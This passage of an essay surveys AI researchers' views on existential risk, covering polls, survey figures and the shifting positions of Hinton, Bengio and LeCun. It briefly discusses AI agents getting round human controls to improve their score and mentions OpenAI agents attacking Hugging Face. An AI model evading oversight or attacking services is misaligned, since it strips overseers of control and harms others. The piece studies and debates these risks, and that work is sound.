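Alexander did not think the field had split into two camps. The sceptics he read kept making two points that people worried about superintelligence also accepted: nobody was near human-level AI, and banning AI research would be idiotic. In the table of predictions Armstrong had compiled, his own gave the latest date. Both groups also supported some preliminary research, and neither wanted panic.

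His best evidence came from LeCun, whom he considered the most vocal sceptic. LeCun had written that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines." Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom the press also presented as a sceptic, said the stakes justified some work even if the chance of disaster was small.

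Alexander was right about LeCun and Horvitz, but his summary fits Brooks and Ng less well. Brooks had called the worry a waste of time, and within a year Ng complained about resources spent on a "phantom". Alexander also admitted that a serious disagreement remained over how fast to act. The disagreement depended mostly on whether AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to respond. He suspected that most AI researchers had not understood this possibility.

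### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter by polling distinguished researchers, all fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, on when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people replied, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
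| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published these figures in an MIT Technology Review article whose headline said that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

One of the 80 was Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that the poll asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expected catastrophe in 2050 would have given the same answer as someone who expected paradise that year. They added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts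 considered superintelligence inevitable, and that by his reasoning people should also ignore climate change.

They preferred Bostrom and Müller's survey of the most-cited AI scientists because, unlike Etzioni's, it included a question about danger. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic. That question was much more relevant, but only 29 people had replied, so Etzioni had the better sample.

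In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that scientists should assess claims about risk with data, a view his critics shared. He did not defend using predictions of when superintelligence would arrive to judge how dangerous it would be.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed people who recently published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, asking both when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it might be. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a more demanding standard than the one in Bostrom's survey. Each person gives the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%, and AI Impacts combines the answers.

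*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 version of the question about danger, which asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent would therefore also count an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

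The most recent survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports its results.

| Survey | Replies and response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of extinction or similar | Wanted more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
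| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 counted | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

The 2016 extinction figure comes from a slightly different question, about the chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with extinction as the example.

In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also drew its 2023 respondents from six publications rather than two conferences, so the two groups are not quite comparable. Support for safety research rose earlier, reaching 69% by the summer of 2022, when the median date had hardly moved. Most of these researchers therefore already disagreed with Ng about whether the work was worth doing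 before ChatGPT came out.

Answers about extinction in the latest survey vary widely. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. Yet when asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than at present, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Many researchers evidently see a real chance of catastrophe but do not want to slow down, either because they think slowing would not help or because they expect the benefits to be worth the risk.

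### How far to trust the numbers

The dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts phrases the question. When it asked in December 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the median year was 2098. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job, so the two answers ought to be close, but they are 56 years apart and AI Impacts does not fully know why. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reported a gap in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A later AI Impacts analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the two questions and recommends quoting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this cautious range gives little support to Brooks's "centuries".

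A second problem is who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about how far AI can go. In the latest survey, about 760 people put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. AI Impacts had sent out 19,874 invitations, so if everyone who did not answer would have given less than 10%, the true share would be about 4% instead of 51%. That assumption is implausible, but with a response rate of 10%, the people who answered could still differ greatly from those who did not. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the leading AI companies now publish less at these conferences and their researchers are probably under-represented.

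Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey and linked it to the effective altruism movement, which regards AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. In the survey's defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that everyone who completed it was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four variants, and that the median answer to each variant was 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to suspicions about the wording, but it leaves open whether the people who never replied would have answered differently.

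Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, using an open question that did not suggest extinction as an answer. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This result is compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fraud and false news, which are already here. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

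So neither side can claim that the profession supports it. Researchers do not generally expect disaster, and most rank other problems higher. But the magazines told readers in 2015 that real AI researchers saw nothing to worry about, and the first AI Impacts survey contradicted that a year later.

### Brooks and Harris: can anyone test the claim?

In March 2018 Brooks debated the writer and podcaster Sam Harris at a private Amazon conference in Palm Springs. Harris argued that because companies and countries were racing towards AI, researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks replied. Metz, who obtained a recording, took this to mean that nobody could prove the claim right or wrong, which is a serious insult among scientists. Harris said he would take it personally if it made sense. Etzioni then came up from the audience, encouraged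 by Brooks, and criticised Harris for three minutes. He said the idea of starting to worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. By then AI Impacts had found that nearly half of the researchers who answered its first survey wanted more work on AI's risks.

Brooks had a point that Harris's warning is hard to test. Nobody can build a hundred superintelligent machines and count how many destroy the world, and if none appears for 50 years, Harris can say that it is still coming. But a forecast that malevolent AI is centuries away is also hard to test, since nobody alive will see it fail. Brooks seems to have felt the need for something better, and in January 2018, two months before the debate, he made predictions with dates attached.

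The parts of the argument are easier to test than the whole. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that capable AI agents tend to get round human controls whenever doing so improves their score. She thinks a certain experiment has an 80% chance of showing this behaviour if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

- If the behaviour appears, her estimate becomes (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), which is about 31%.
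- If it does not appear, her estimate becomes (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), which is about 3%.

The numbers are invented, but evidence can count against the fear as well as for it, which is what Brooks was asking for. Harris's remark about racing can also be checked, because companies in a race would be expected to release systems before dealing with known faults. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts a little against him, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face counts in favour of the hypothesis about controls. The step from there to the end of humanity remains untested and rests on argument, as Brooks was entitled to say.

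### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Two of the most eminent builders later moved closer to those who had warned about superintelligence. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks, had never been as relaxed as Brooks or Ng. In November 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the New Yorker that Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Hinton feared that governments would use it to terrorise people, and said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He kept doing his research because the prospect of discovery was too attractive.

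Hinton mostly changed his mind about when machines would become cleverer than people. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He had been impressed by how much knowledge the new language models held, although they had far fewer connections than a human brain. He also pointed out that copies of a network can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned, whereas people can only pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. After years of trying to make artificial networks more like the brain, he came to suspect that the artificial ones learned in a better way.

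In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said "nobody knows how to estimate it". The 10% figure expresses serious worry, but he did not calculate it from anything, so it should be treated with caution.

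Bengio changed his view more. In 2015 LeCun cited him as writing that there was "quite a bit of time", and in January 2016 Bengio told MIT Technology Review that some people grossly overestimated the progress in AI. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton also signed the statement. Bengio has since said in a TED talk that researchers had expected such AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now take only a few years. He is most worried about systems that act rather than only answer questions. In March 2026 he told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

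He also gave a less flattering reason for changing his mind so late. In an August 2023 blog essay, he wrote that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that this had made it hard for him to take the danger to heart even though he had read about it years earlier. If he is right, long experience of building AI can make a person slower to see a problem with it.

These changes of mind carry some weight, because neither Hinton nor Bengio gained commercially by them and Hinton gave up a job. They also show that expertise was little help in predicting timing. Both men understood neural networks as well as anyone in 2015, yet by their own account they were badly wrong about how fast the networks would improve, and they could now be wrong in the opposite direction.

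Some people at the leading AI companies now sound more worried than most outsiders. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

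This might be peculiar to Anthropic, which attracts people who worry about AI. But Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Anyone who argued in 2015 that the public should trust the people closest to the machines would now have to tell it to trust Hubinger. It would be better to rely on these people for what their systems can do today, and to ask for their reasons when they predict catastrophe.

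### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun has not changed his view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as effectively zero, compared with 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops a different kind of AI, so he too now has a commercial interest in his view.

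He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have no proper model of the physical world. For several years he supported this with a calculation. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, the probability is about 37% for 1,000 pieces and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 pieces. By this calculation, a language model should almost never complete a long task correctly.

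The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, which is no longer true. Models now check their work, run the programs they have written and go back when something fails. METR has measured models completing tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which they could not do without recovering from mistakes. LeCun's broader point, that a machine which has only read about the world lacks something that even a cat has, is stronger, and the slow progress of robots supports it.

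Like Pinker, LeCun denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He proposes machines that predict the results of their actions and choose the actions that best meet an objective, within guardrails that engineers build in and the machines cannot override. He expects engineers to improve these guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines.

This is a more definite safety plan than Brooks or Ng offered in 2014 and 2015. But a machine that searches for the action that best meets its objective is the kind Russell warned about, more so than a language model that has only learned to continue a text. Like the minimum-clearance rule in the warehouse example, LeCun's guardrails protect only what the designers have thought of.
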